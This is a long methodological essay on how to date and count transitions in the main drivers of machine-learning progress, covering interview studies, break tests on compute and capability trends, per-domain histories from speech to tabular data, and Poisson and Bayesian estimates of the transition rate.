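Interviewers can ask people what they mean, which solves the problem of changing terminology but reveals disagreements about what counts as a change. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers, who described shifts in method every few years. Many called these "paradigm shifts", a term the interviewers deliberately left undefined, so each person applied their own definition.

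The researchers disagreed most about recent developments. One was prompting, which means giving a finished model written instructions instead of training it for each task. Several described it as a paradigm shift or a promising direction, but most thought people were currently working on prompts instead of something more fundamental, and one called it "just poking at the model".

Interviewees who saw pretraining as the latest shift disagreed about making pretrained models bigger. Some saw it as a reliable method that required little new thought. A minority thought recent scaling was fundamentally different, because larger models had started to show new abilities, whereas earlier efforts had brought diminishing returns. Depending on the interviewee, the years from 2018 to 2023 could contain one, two or three shifts.

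ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out while the interviews were under way, and the interviewees often referred to them. The sample leaves out people who left the field because of earlier transitions. Every interviewee had at least three relevant publications, and most worked at Western institutions. One described colleagues from linguistics who had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them. Those former colleagues might date or describe the transition to statistical or neural methods differently.

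Gururaja and colleagues used citation counts mainly to check what people told them. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology cited the BERT paper. Only two other papers have passed 20% in a single year. The paper that introduced the transformer reached 27% in 2021, and one on GloVe, an older method for representing words as lists of numbers, reached 21% in 2019.

The interviews alone did not clearly show when half of language researchers had adopted pretraining. In 2021, nearly half of all papers cited a single pretrained model, and in Zhu and Rzeszotarski's data the share of papers mentioning language models reached 54% at the end of that year. Citations and mentions are only rough signs of use, but they make 2021 a better estimate than 2023.

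### How a break test works

Measured trends avoid most of these arguments about words. A break test asks whether two growth rates describe a series better than one. Epoch AI published a clear example in a 2024 analysis of training compute, and the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Plot the logarithm of the quantity against time, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line.
2. Fit one line to all the points.
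3. Choose a possible break date and fit a separate line on each side. The lines can meet at that date, which represents a change in the growth rate, or leave a gap, which represents a jump.
4. Repeat this for every possible date and keep the one that fits best. Epoch AI ruled out dates that left fewer than ten systems on either side.
5. Check whether the improvement is big enough to justify the extra line.
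6. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data at random, allowing repeats, and run the test again. After 1,000 rounds, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the break is.

The fifth step is necessary because two lines always fit at least as well as one. A common check is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which for this kind of fit is, up to a constant:

BIC = n · ln(mean squared error) + k · ln(n)

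Here n is the number of points and k is the number of quantities the analyst has to estimate. A lower score is better. Two lines that meet require two more quantities than a single line, the break date and the second slope. With 100 points, this adds 2 · ln(100), or 9.2, to the score, so the break has to reduce the mean squared error by more than about 9% to lower the score overall. With 20 points, it has to reduce the error by more than about 26%, so the analyst can miss a real break in a short series.

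The search can also find a break where none exists. Trying every date makes a convincing break more likely to appear by chance, and the BIC formula penalizes only one extra date. The repeated sampling in the last step helps guard against this, because a break that depends on a few odd points will move around or disappear.

### Three eras of compute, then a revision

Sevilla and colleagues based their three eras on 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months (95% range 17 to 29 months), which is growth of about 1.5-fold a year. After 2010, excluding the very largest systems, it doubled every 5.7 months, or about 4.3-fold a year.

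The exact starting date of deep learning also matters little for the slow period. Ending that period in 2011 instead of 2009 changes its doubling time only from 21.3 to 19.6 months. But we can't confirm from the data that 2010 was the right date. Sevilla and colleagues chose it from the history of deep learning rather than by searching for the best break statistically, and they saw no jump in compute at the switch. The data include only 19 systems from before 2010, so a search would probably have left a wide range of possible dates.

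Sevilla and colleagues start their third era, the Large-Scale Era, in late 2015 with AlphaGo. From then on, some companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the previous trend would have suggested. The researchers first picked out these models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. They acknowledge this and say they aren't confident in the distinction.

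Compute for the large models doubled every 10.3, 10.7 or 11.6 months under three different cut-offs, so the growth rate depends only a little on which one is used. This doesn't show that the large models are a separate category, because every cut-off assumes they are. Sevilla and colleagues presume that large corporate training budgets made these models possible, so even if the era is real, it reflects a change in spending rather than technique.

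Earlier estimates show that a few extreme systems can matter a lot in a short window. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while Alex Lyzhov found one of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Together, these results look like a dramatic break around 2018, but the fast rate depended largely on the dates and the grouping. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.7 months from their own data when they used a similar window to Amodei and Hernandez and treated all the systems as one group.

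By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many estimates of training compute. It also replaced the hand-picked group of large models with a simpler definition of the frontier, systems that were among the ten largest when they came out. The results depended on which systems Epoch AI included.

| Systems | Preferred description | Estimated break | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable systems, 2010–2024 | One steady trend | None reliable | 4.1-fold a year |
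| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | Slowdown | 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2-fold a year |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | Slowdown | 2018 | 3.3-fold a year |
| Ten largest language models | Slowdown | Mid-2020 (April 2019 to December 2021) | 5.0-fold a year |

For all notable systems, the best-fitting change in growth rate came in December 2018, but the range ran from November 2013 to October 2023. That covers almost the whole series, so the break isn't much use for dating a transition. The slowdown among the ten largest systems is much better supported, because the test selected it in every resampled dataset.

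AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero strongly affect the frontier results. Unlike most other models on the list, they used most of their compute to generate games to learn from. Epoch AI therefore prefers to leave them out, but the slowdown remains with or without them.

The cause of the slowdown around 2018 is uncertain. Epoch AI suggests that before then researchers were using much less compute than was available, so they could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10^22 operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth slowed. The break for language models in mid-2020 is easier to explain. Language models started out small and grew faster than other systems until the largest ones caught up with the rest of the frontier, around the time of GPT-3.

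After this revision, the Large-Scale Era is barely a separate trend. In the original study, the large models' compute grew about 2.3-fold a year, well below the rate for other systems. With the new definition and more data, frontier models' compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, close to the rate for notable systems as a whole. Anyone who had counted the start of the third era as a transition would have had to remove it after researchers changed their definition of a large model.

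### The faster progress since 2024

The latest breaks are in measures of what models can do. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, based on data up to December 2025. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before the break. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has lasted about two years.

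METR's measure of task length has also been growing faster. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported that it had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These figures cover three periods and don't estimate when the trend changed. Either one sudden break or a gradual speedup would make the doubling time shorter with each later starting year.

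METR has since corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. This makes little difference to the trend, because a 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, and a doubling time of 89 days gives nearly eight doublings between the start of 2024 and late 2025. If only the newest values fell, the doubling time would rise to roughly 93 days.

A more serious limit is the difficulty of the tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current task set, and the best models reached that level in the spring of 2026. Its measure therefore can't show whether the fast trend has continued since then.

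The timing of the speed-up doesn't fit well with the obvious explanation, reasoning models. The break in Epoch AI's index came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the speed-up in METR's trend even earlier.

The gap could partly result from how the test works. Suppose the index had been rising by 8 points a year until September 2024, when a new kind of model raised it by 3 points at once, and it then rose by 15 points a year. The later line would start 3 points above the earlier one. Extended backwards, it approaches the earlier line at 15 − 8 = 7 points a year, so the two cross 3/7 of a year earlier, in April. A test that forces the lines to meet could therefore date the break several months too early. This example is only an illustration, but an analyst could check for the effect by allowing a jump as well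 as a change in growth rate.

Reasoning training may not fully explain the speed-up, because models without it also fit METR's faster trend. Something else, such as better data or more compute, may have started the speed-up, and reasoning models may then have sustained it. For now, anyone counting transitions should record a break in early to mid-2024 with an unknown cause, separately from the provisional transition to reasoning models.

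### Matching breaks with transitions

A transition can happen without a break in the trend data. Neither compute growth nor algorithmic progress clearly sped up when most language researchers switched to the transformer. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, compute doubled every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and, for all but the largest systems, every 5.9 months from 2016 to 2022.

A trend can also break without a transition. Bigger budgets can explain the large models of late 2015, and catching up with the frontier can explain the language-model slowdown of 2020. Counting every break as a new driver would add both to the list.

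After finding a break in the trend data, the counter can search papers and benchmark records from the surrounding years and apply the usual coding rule to each candidate. If no candidate passes, the counter keeps the break in the notes with the best explanation for it.

A break in a trend can easily fall near a transition by chance, so a match is weak confirmation on its own. The first-result dates for the six transitions in the last section are 2009, 2010, 2014, 2017, 2018 and 2024. If a break counts as a match whenever it falls within one calendar year of any of these dates, 12 of the 16 years from 2010 to 2025 qualify, and a break placed at random would match three times out of four. If adoption and benchmark-dominance dates are also allowed, almost every year qualifies. A match is stronger evidence if the counter has said beforehand which transition should affect which measure, in which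 direction and after how long.

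## Choosing between one count for the field and separate counts by domain

The move to deep learning is one transition in a history of machine learning as a whole, but a series of transitions in a count by domain. The series started in speech recognition around 2009 and hadn't finished by 2026. Speech, images and translation switched early, and little of the old approach survived. Protein structure prediction switched later but thoroughly. In Go, chess, weather forecasting and tabular data, neural networks took over only part of the work.

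### Go and chess

*Learning to Play* (2026) divides Go programs into three groups. Programs such as GNU Go relied on hand-coded heuristics and played like a medium-strength amateur. MoGo and Crazy Stone used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing on from it many times, partly at random, and they reached strong amateur level. AlphaGo and its successors combined this search with neural networks and became better than any human. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), progress from random simulations had stalled below professional strength before programs used neural networks.

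Go therefore changed its driver twice, to Monte Carlo tree search around 2006 and to neural networks in 2015. The first change fits badly into the coding rule for training methods, because Monte Carlo tree search neither stores much expert knowledge nor learns from data. A coder limited to the rule's five categories would probably file it under hand-written rules and record only the switch to neural networks, while a coder who wrote categories for Go would record both changes.

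Go programs kept using tree search but changed how they judged positions. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, note that AlphaGo and its successors have mostly relied on Monte Carlo tree search. In AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, a single network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, so the program no longer needed random simulations.

The open-source Go program KataGo extends the technology of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's more general successor, according to Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo has since added a transformer-based network. *Transformers are here*, from the analysis service AI Sensei, reports that this network gives significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed. A count by architecture may soon need to include a switch to transformers in Go, years after the same switch in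 language processing.

In chess, AlphaZero beat the leading program, Stockfish, in 2017, although critics disputed the conditions of the match. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through possible moves and skips lines that can't affect its choice. Until August 2020, it scored the positions it reached with formulas that experts had written and tuned. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes how the developers then added a small neural network that could do the scoring instead. In 60,000 test games, the version with the network took 63% of the points against the version with handcrafted formulas.

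The formulas stayed in the program until Stockfish 16.1 removed them in 2024. The classical search remains, and Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Stockfish's developers report that Stockfish 19, released in 2026, consistently takes the top spot in engine championships. Chess has therefore switched drivers if the driver is whatever evaluates the positions, but not if it is the search.

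### Protein structure and weather

Protein structure prediction means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Researchers test their methods every two years in a blind contest called CASP. Earlier programs assembled structures from fragments of known proteins and used statistics from related sequences. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a deep learning system, came first in 2018. In 2020 its successor predicted the structures of most single proteins in the contest about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Leading entries in 2022 and 2024 mostly built on AlphaFold. This is the clearest replacement of the five, although the new systems still use related sequences as input.

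Weather forecasting started with a different kind of driver, since forecasters simulated the atmosphere with physical equations rather than machine learning. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) cites papers from 2022 onwards in which machine-learned models began to rival or beat those simulations. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, put its own learned model, AIFS, into full operation in February 2025.

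That July, ECMWF (2025) added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. It beat physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures, but its grid points were 31 km apart instead of 9 km. ECMWF called its physics-based system indispensable for fine detail. In May 2026, ECMWF (2026) upgraded both systems on the same day. The learned system was better at predicting waves and snow cover, but in its planning slides, ECMWF (2026) expects the two to keep evolving together.

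Other weather services have made similar choices. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that new learned models in the United States supplement the physics-based ones instead of replacing them. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* describes a British model about as accurate as the existing global one, but warns that learned models tend to blur cold fronts and storm centres because training to minimise average error rewards averaged forecasts.

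Most learned models also depend on the physics-based ones. They start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of the current atmosphere, and they learn from decades of such estimates. An official at the US agency told reporters that much of the gain in skill came from this training data. A prototype in ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) avoids both kinds of dependence. It learns directly from satellite, aircraft and weather-station readings, and starts a forecast by stepping through the latest 30 hours of them. For now it uses only some of the available observations. Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, reports that forecasts up to six weeks ahead are also still experimental.

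A coder could therefore give weather a first-result date of 2022 and a first operational date of 2025, but couldn't yet say that the old driver had been replaced. It is also debatable whether weather belongs in a history of machine learning's drivers, since someone who counts only cases where one kind of machine learning replaced another would leave it out, along with Go and chess.

### Tables, where trees held out

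Tabular data is data arranged in rows and columns, such as a bank's customer records. The usual driver here was the tree ensemble, which combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks from 2022 and 2023 in which tree ensembles beat neural networks trained separately on each table. By then deep learning had led in image recognition for ten years.

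The recent challenge comes from networks pretrained on a huge number of tables. Such a network takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and fills in the missing labels, with no further training. Google trained its version, TabFM, entirely on artificial tables. Google reports that TabFM came first on 51 datasets from the TabArena benchmark among models of this kind not tuned to individual datasets. It also reports that no tree ensemble on its own made the top twelve in either half of the benchmark, though systems that combine several kinds of model did.

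*Beyond IID* (2026), a broader benchmark, tested 11 models on 142 datasets. The pretrained networks did best on small tables whose training and test rows were drawn at random from the same source, and were competitive on many others with up to 100,000 rows. But trees and conventional neural networks remained better on larger tables and on grouped data, where a model has to make predictions for groups absent from its training data, such as a new hospital.

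The researchers never ran two of the three pretrained networks on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, and they filled in the missing scores with those of a default random forest, a type of tree ensemble. The gap on large tables therefore partly reflects where these networks can run with reasonable computing resources. But a practitioner with a million rows faces the same limit, so it would be premature to record a finished transition.

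The table gives first-result dates for all eight domains, with an asterisk where the date is disputable.

| Domain | Earlier driver | First result | State by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Gaussian mixture models | 2009* | Replaced |
| Image classification | Hand-designed image features | 2010* | Replaced |
| Translation | Statistical translation | 2014* | Replaced |
| Go | Tree search with random simulations | 2015 | Networks judge positions, search remains |
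| Chess | Handcrafted evaluation | 2017* | Networks judge positions, search remains |
| Protein structure | Fragments and sequence statistics | 2018 | Replaced for most single proteins |
| Weather forecasting | Physical simulation | 2022* | Both in operation |
| Tabular data | Tree ensembles | 2023* | Ahead on small tables, behind on large or grouped ones |

### Counting task by task in language processing

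The number of domains can grow much further if every task gets its own history. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (Tianxiang Sun et al., 2021) does this for language tasks such as translation, summarization and parsing. It lists seven "paradigms", which are forms in which researchers pose a task, not drivers.

The paradigm can change while the task and the data stay the same. To decide whether a film review is positive, a model can classify the text. Alternatively, a developer can add the words "It was" to the end of the review and have a language model predict the next word, with "fantastic" meaning positive.

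Sun and his co-authors collected papers from 2012 to 2021, treated each task's 2012 form as the original, and recorded the first paper to use each different form. They list 26 shifts in ten tasks. There was one shift a year from 2015 to 2017, then five in 2018, two in 2019, ten in 2020 and six in 2021.

With 26 shifts in ten years, language processing had one about every 4.6 months. A single task averaged one every 3.8 years, since ten tasks over ten years make 100 task-years. Both figures are correct for shifts of this kind, but neither is a rate of driver transitions. The list records when a new form first appeared, however few researchers used it, so the old form could still have been dominant years later.

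The shifts also have common sources. Four of the 26 come from the GPT-3 paper, because it tested one language model on text classification, question answering, translation and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Three more come from a 2018 paper that recast many tasks as question answering. Eighteen date from 2019 or later, after the first well-known pretrained transformers appeared.

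### Three rates from one history

Suppose that eight domains each switch drivers once in 36 years, roughly the time from 1990 to 2026. Someone can calculate three rates from this:

| Rate | Calculation | Average interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any domain | 8 switches in 36 years | 4.5 years | Will at least one of these domains switch? |
| One domain | 8 switches in 8 × 36 = 288 domain-years | 36 years | Will weather forecasting switch? |
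| Whole field | 1 switch in 36 years | 36 years | Will the main driver of machine learning change? |

At these rates, a forecaster should expect 1.1 switches over the next five years across all domains combined, but only 0.14 in any one domain or in the field counted as a single unit. The 0.14 figure is the relevant one for estimating whether the driver behind today's general AI models will last until 2031. Using the combined rate of one switch every 4.5 years would overstate the expected number of switches eightfold.

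The any-domain rate also depends on how finely the counter divides the field. Splitting image recognition into classifying pictures, finding objects and outlining them turns eight domains into ten and shortens the interval from 4.5 years to 3.6, even though the history is the same. An any-domain rate is useful only when it appears with its list of domains, and only for questions about that list.

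The one-domain and whole-field rates agree here because every domain switched exactly once. Adding Go's earlier move to tree search brings the total to nine switches, so the any-domain interval becomes 4 years and the one-domain interval 32, while the whole-field interval is still 36. Removing tabular data's switch as unfinished instead leaves seven switches, which gives an any-domain interval of 5.1 years and a one-domain interval of 41.

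One domain can also break from a trend that the others follow. Sevilla and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the number of model parameters doubled every 18 to 24 months in all domains from 2000 to 2021. But in language models, growth sped up between 2016 and 2018, to a doubling every 4 to 8 months. A forecaster interested in language models would want that domain's history, because an average over the field could hide the change.

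Measuring how often a new driver arises requires counting origins instead of switches, so none of the three rates measures it directly. The eight switches in this example have one origin, which gives a count of one in 36 years.

### Why eight switches are not eight pieces of evidence

Most of the eight switches were possible because of the same advances, namely graphics processors, larger datasets and better ways to train deep networks. When the cost of training a deep network falls, for example, it falls for both speech and Go. The switches are therefore not independent. If they were, they would give a forecaster much more evidence than one switch could.

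The timing fits a shared cause. The first results in the eight domains run from 2009 to 2023, with an average of two years between them, and the table has none between 1990 and 2008. If eight independent dates fell at random over 36 years, the probability that they would all land within 14 years of one another is:

8r⁷ − 7r⁸, where r = 14/36

This comes to about 0.7%. The domains are on the list because they moved to the same driver, so some clustering was inevitable. The clustering is also why the 4.5-year interval does not fit any part of the history. A forecaster using it in 2005 would have expected about three switches since 1990, and one using it from 2009 to 2023 would have expected too few.

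The domains also influenced each other directly. AlphaGo used convolutional networks, which had already transformed image recognition. AlphaZero adapted AlphaGo's method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and volunteers then built an open-source version called Leela Chess Zero. The small network in Stockfish came from shogi programs, and the Stockfish and Leela teams improved it together for Stockfish 14. The training data for Stockfish 19 is hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network.

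Programs for smaller games also borrow methods. In Gomocup (2026), a tournament for programs that play gomoku (five in a row), one entrant used a version of AlphaZero's algorithm, another used a transformer, and a third used a network of the same type as Stockfish's. Adding shogi and gomoku as separate domains would bring the count to ten, but it wouldn't identify any new invention.

In weather forecasting, even separate organisations don't decide independently. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* describes a joint project with 17 national weather services that share methods, results and computing resources. If all 17 adopt learned models, counting 17 separate adoptions would mostly measure the spread of one project.

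Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If n cases have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as this many independent cases:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.9, eight domains count as about 1.1 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 1.8, so even moderate dependence removes most of the apparent evidence. We can only guess the true correlation, because estimating it would require several drivers that had each had the chance to spread through these domains. But the histories suggest that it is high. If so, the eight switches provide little more evidence about how often new drivers arise than a single event would.

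Separate counts by domain are better evidence about how a driver spreads once it exists. Deep learning took about 14 years to get from its first result in speech to its first result on tables. It reached domains with plenty of labelled data early and was slow to displace methods that already worked well. A forecaster who believes a new driver has just appeared could reasonably use the lags between domains to estimate when it might reach weather forecasting, although the list leaves out domains that never switched.

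### Grouping and weighting domains

Someone who wants a count between one and eight can group the domains or weight them. One way to group them is by shared origin, putting together domains that got the new driver from the same place. Go and chess would form one group, speech, images and translation perhaps another, and the remaining three could stand alone, which makes five events. The objection is that the borders between groups are arbitrary. Go's networks came from image recognition, so Go could just as well be grouped with images. Tracing the origins back far enough puts all eight domains in one group, so the count depends on how far back the person counting chooses to go.

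Another approach is to weight each domain by research effort, for example by its share of papers or researchers. This prevents gomoku from counting as much as translation. But researchers crowd into a domain after a new driver starts working there, so the weights would favour domains that switched. Fixing the weights at the start of the period avoids this, but it gives almost no weight to learned weather forecasting, which barely existed in 1990. Paper counts also omit much of the research companies do in private.

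Weighting domains by economic use, measured by revenue or by the number of organisations that rely on a system, might suit a forecast about jobs or productivity. Tabular data would then get a large weight, since banks, insurers and hospitals keep much of their information in tables. However, good figures are scarce, and a domain can become valuable because of the switch. It is also hard to see why a domain's revenue should affect how often someone invents a better technique.

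The choice of weights can move the date of a field-wide transition by more than a decade. If the field counts as having switched once domains with more than half the total weight have had a first result, equal weights put the transition in 2017, when chess becomes the fifth of the eight domains to have one. Giving speech and images 30% each moves the date to 2010. Giving tabular data half the weight moves it to 2023, because the other seven domains add up to exactly half and so fall short of a majority. Each weighting still gives one field-wide transition. For a rate, it is simpler to count the shared origin once and keep weighted versions for questions about research or the economy.

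### Have general-purpose models merged the domains?

Past driver transitions could spread slowly because each domain had its own systems. If one general model now handles many domains, the next transition could reach all of them at once, and separate counts would no longer make sense.

Within language processing, shared models have largely replaced separate models for each task. Sun and his co-authors argued in 2021 that a single model could replace many task-specific ones, because it would need less labelled data and be cheaper to deploy. People now use the same large language models to translate, summarise and answer questions, and many of these models also accept images and speech. A better way of training such models would probably improve results on all these tasks at once.

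Specialised systems still lead in the other five domains. KataGo and Stockfish each play one type of game. AIFS learns from weather data, and TabFM, with about 400 million parameters, learned from artificial tables and no text. ECMWF's *From question to forecast* (2026) explores using general-purpose AI agents to help people find and use the centre's data, while other models do the forecasting.

A recent experiment with games also found a large gap between general methods and a specialist. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to develop algorithms that could play many games. On a small Go board, with 1,600 simulations per move, the best type of algorithm won an average of 9.6% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. With 100 simulations, it won 1.2%. The experiment didn't test a language model as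 a player, and an algorithm written only for Go might do better, but the result gives no sign that general methods are about to replace the specialist.

General models could still become important in these domains by helping to build the specialised systems. The best results in Kong and colleagues' comparison came from a version of TabFM for which a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, designed the data preparation. On classification tasks, this version scored 1,941 on a chess-style rating scale, compared with 1,769 for TabFM alone. TabFM still made the predictions, so a coder who looks at the predicting component would record no change, while one who looks for the source of the latest gains might record one.

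A field-wide switch looks more plausible for architecture than for training method. The domains increasingly share an architecture, the transformer, which now works on text, Go positions and tables, so a better general-purpose architecture could spread quickly. Their training signals still differ. KataGo learns from games against itself, AIFS from records of past weather and language models mainly from text. The training that produced reasoning models in 2024 changed the leading language models within a year, but it didn't change how developers train Stockfish or AIFS.

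For a forecast that starts in 2026, it seems reasonable to combine translation, speech and images into one domain and keep the other five separate, since general models increasingly serve all three. If each of the resulting six domains still switches once in 36 years, the average time between switches across all domains rises from 4.5 years, the figure for eight domains, to 6. A forecaster who keeps the old figure would expect too many switches.

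## Turning a list of dates into a rate

A rate is the number of transitions divided by the number of years in which someone would have counted a transition if one had happened. The landmarks in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* are a convenient first example: modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, RLHF in 2022 and inference-time reasoning in 2024. Most of these added to earlier methods rather than replacing them, so the result isn't strictly a rate of driver transitions, but the arithmetic is the same for any list.

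### The exposure window

The list has four landmarks in the 16 years from 2010 to 2026, but only three should count towards the rate. The window starts in 2010 only because a landmark happened then, so it was bound to contain at least one. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* that an event which was certain to be in the data gives no information about the rate. Three landmarks in 16 years is 0.19 a year, or one every 5.3 years. Counting all four would overestimate the rate at one every four years.

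The 2010 landmark does count if the start of the window was chosen for some other reason. Someone who decided in advance to study 2005 to 2026 would count all four landmarks in 21 years, which is also 0.19 per year.

Often there is no independent starting date. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. Wikipedia lists three, the earliest in the second century, and it is unclear how far back records would show such a pandemic. The best anyone can do is start the period at the earliest one and count only the other two.

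The end of the window needs the same care. Stopping in 2024, at the latest landmark, leaves out two years without a landmark and raises the rate to three in 14 years, or 0.21 per year. Mean intervals between listed events always leave out the time after the last event, which is why the same landmarks gave a mean of 4.7 years when the published lists were compared and give 5.3 here.

### A constant rate and its uncertainty

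The usual model for such counts is the Poisson process. It assumes that transitions arrive at a constant average rate λ and that one transition makes the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of exactly n transitions in T years is then:

P(n) = e^(−λT) · (λT)ⁿ / n!

If the true rate is three transitions in 16 years, the formula gives only a 22% chance of seeing exactly three in any particular 16 years. It gives a 20% chance of seeing one or none and an 18% chance of seeing five or more. Someone who by chance saw only one would estimate a third of the true rate.

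A confidence interval turns this around and looks for the rates that fit the observed count. The lower limit is the rate at which three or more transitions would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* has a table of these limits for small counts. For three events they are 0.6187 and 8.7673. Dividing by the time at risk, as StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval* does for illnesses per person-year, gives the limits for the rate:

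- lower: 0.6187 / 16 = 0.04 a year, or one every 26 years
- upper: 8.7673 / 16 = 0.55 a year, or one every 2 years

So the list is compatible with one landmark every 2 to 26 years. This range is slightly cautious, because "exact" intervals contain the true value more than 95% of the time. A less cautious formula on the same McMaster page gives limits of 1.0203 and 8.8212, which would lower the top of the range from 26 years to 16 and hardly change the bottom.

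The upper limit here is 14 times the lower one. The gap narrows slowly as the number of events grows. In a table from McGill University, the limits for 28 events are 18.61 and 40.47, so the upper limit is still more than twice the lower one. Any existing list of 28 driver transitions is that long only because it uses very fine categories or counts the same driver in many domains.

### What a prior adds

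A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, the beliefs about the rate held before looking at the data. Forecasters have often used Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S successes in T trials. But years have no natural division into trials, and the estimate depends on the division chosen. In Sevilla and Erdil's example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 67% chance that the next decade will also have none, while treating it as ten trials gives 52%.

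They replace the rule with a prior whose density is proportional to 1/λ, a form that stays the same whatever the unit of time. After S events in T years, the posterior for λ is a gamma distribution with mean S/T. For the landmarks, the mean is again 0.19 per year, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.45.

Sevilla and Erdil also recommend adding one imaginary event, because otherwise the formula would imply that a process with no events so far will never produce one. They admit that this makes forecasts aggressive. The effect is large when there are few events. They calculate a 38% chance that Chile will go seven and a half years without a very large earthquake, using a window that opens on the earliest of three earthquakes. Adding the imaginary event, which that calculation leaves out, would lower the figure to 23%. With 14 earthquakes since 1906, the same change lowers the figure only from 44%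 to 42%.

Other priors add real information. The reliability handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives a simple method for machine breakdowns (see the extract *Likelihood ratio tests*). The engineer expresses prior knowledge as a number of failures, a, in a number of hours, b, then adds the new failures to a and the new hours to b. If the earlier data are only partly trustworthy, the engineer can halve both numbers first. If the engineer has only a rough guess at the rate, the handbook suggests setting a to 1 and b to 0.69 times the typical interval between failures.

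The table does this for the landmarks, in years. The last row uses the five switches in Domingos's list between 1958 and 2010, at half weight because that list has its own faults.

| Prior | Events added | Years added | Mean rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in any unit of time | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.04–0.45 |
| The same, plus one imaginary event | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.07–0.55 |
| Rough guess of one every 50 years | 1 | 34.7 | 0.08 | 0.02–0.17 |
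| Domingos's list at half weight | 2.5 | 26 | 0.13 | 0.05–0.26 |

The mean varies threefold even though every row uses the same data. Anyone who publishes a Bayesian rate from three events should therefore also publish the prior, and preferably the result under a different prior.

### How the dating rule changes the intervals

Suppose two transitions have first-result dates F₁ and F₂, and lags L₁ and L₂ until some later date, such as benchmark dominance. The later dates are F₁ + L₁ and F₂ + L₂, so the interval between them is:

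(F₂ + L₂) − (F₁ + L₁) = (F₂ − F₁) + (L₂ − L₁)

The interval under the later rule equals the first-result interval plus the change in lag. If the two lags are equal, whatever their length, the interval is the same under both rules. If the second lag is shorter, the transitions look closer together under the later rule.

The first results in speech recognition and translation, for example, came five years apart, in 2009 and 2014, but the lag to dominance fell from four years to two, so their dates of benchmark dominance are 5 − 2 = 3 years apart. For speech and images, the first results were one year apart and the lag fell by two years. The interval is therefore 1 − 2 = −1, meaning that images had the later first result but reached dominance a year before speech.

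Over a longer list the lags in the middle cancel out. Each one lengthens the interval before it and shortens the interval after it by the same amount, so the total span depends only on the first and last lags. This is useful for the six transitions dated earlier, because two of them have no date for benchmark dominance. From speech recognition to reasoning models, the first results span 15 years. The lag fell from four years to zero, so the dominance dates span 11. With five intervals in between, the mean drops from 3 years to 2.2. Transitions appear to be over a third more frequent, although nobody invented anything sooner. (Both end dates for dominance are disputable, and so is treating the six as separate events.)

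### Correcting for transitions still under way

A count made in 2026 can't include a driver that had its first result in 2023 but won't become dominant until 2028. If the rate of transitions and the lag from first result to dominance are both steady, this omission doesn't bias a count by dominance date, because the drivers missing at the end of the window are offset by drivers that became dominant within it but had their first result before it began.

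Most lists don't work like that, though. They admit a driver once it has succeeded and then date it by its first result. The last few years of such a list are incomplete, and the counter should give them less weight when adding up the exposure. Suppose a lag of zero, one, two, three or four years is equally likely, roughly the range in the six cases. A transition with a first result in 2026 then has a one-in-five chance of having succeeded in the same year, and the chance rises with each earlier year:

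| Year of first result | Chance of having succeeded by 2026 | Exposure to count |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2021 | 100% | 11 years |
| 2022 | 100% | 1 year |
| 2023 | 80% | 0.8 years |
| 2024 | 60% | 0.6 years |
| 2025 | 40% | 0.4 years |
| 2026 | 20% | 0.2 years |

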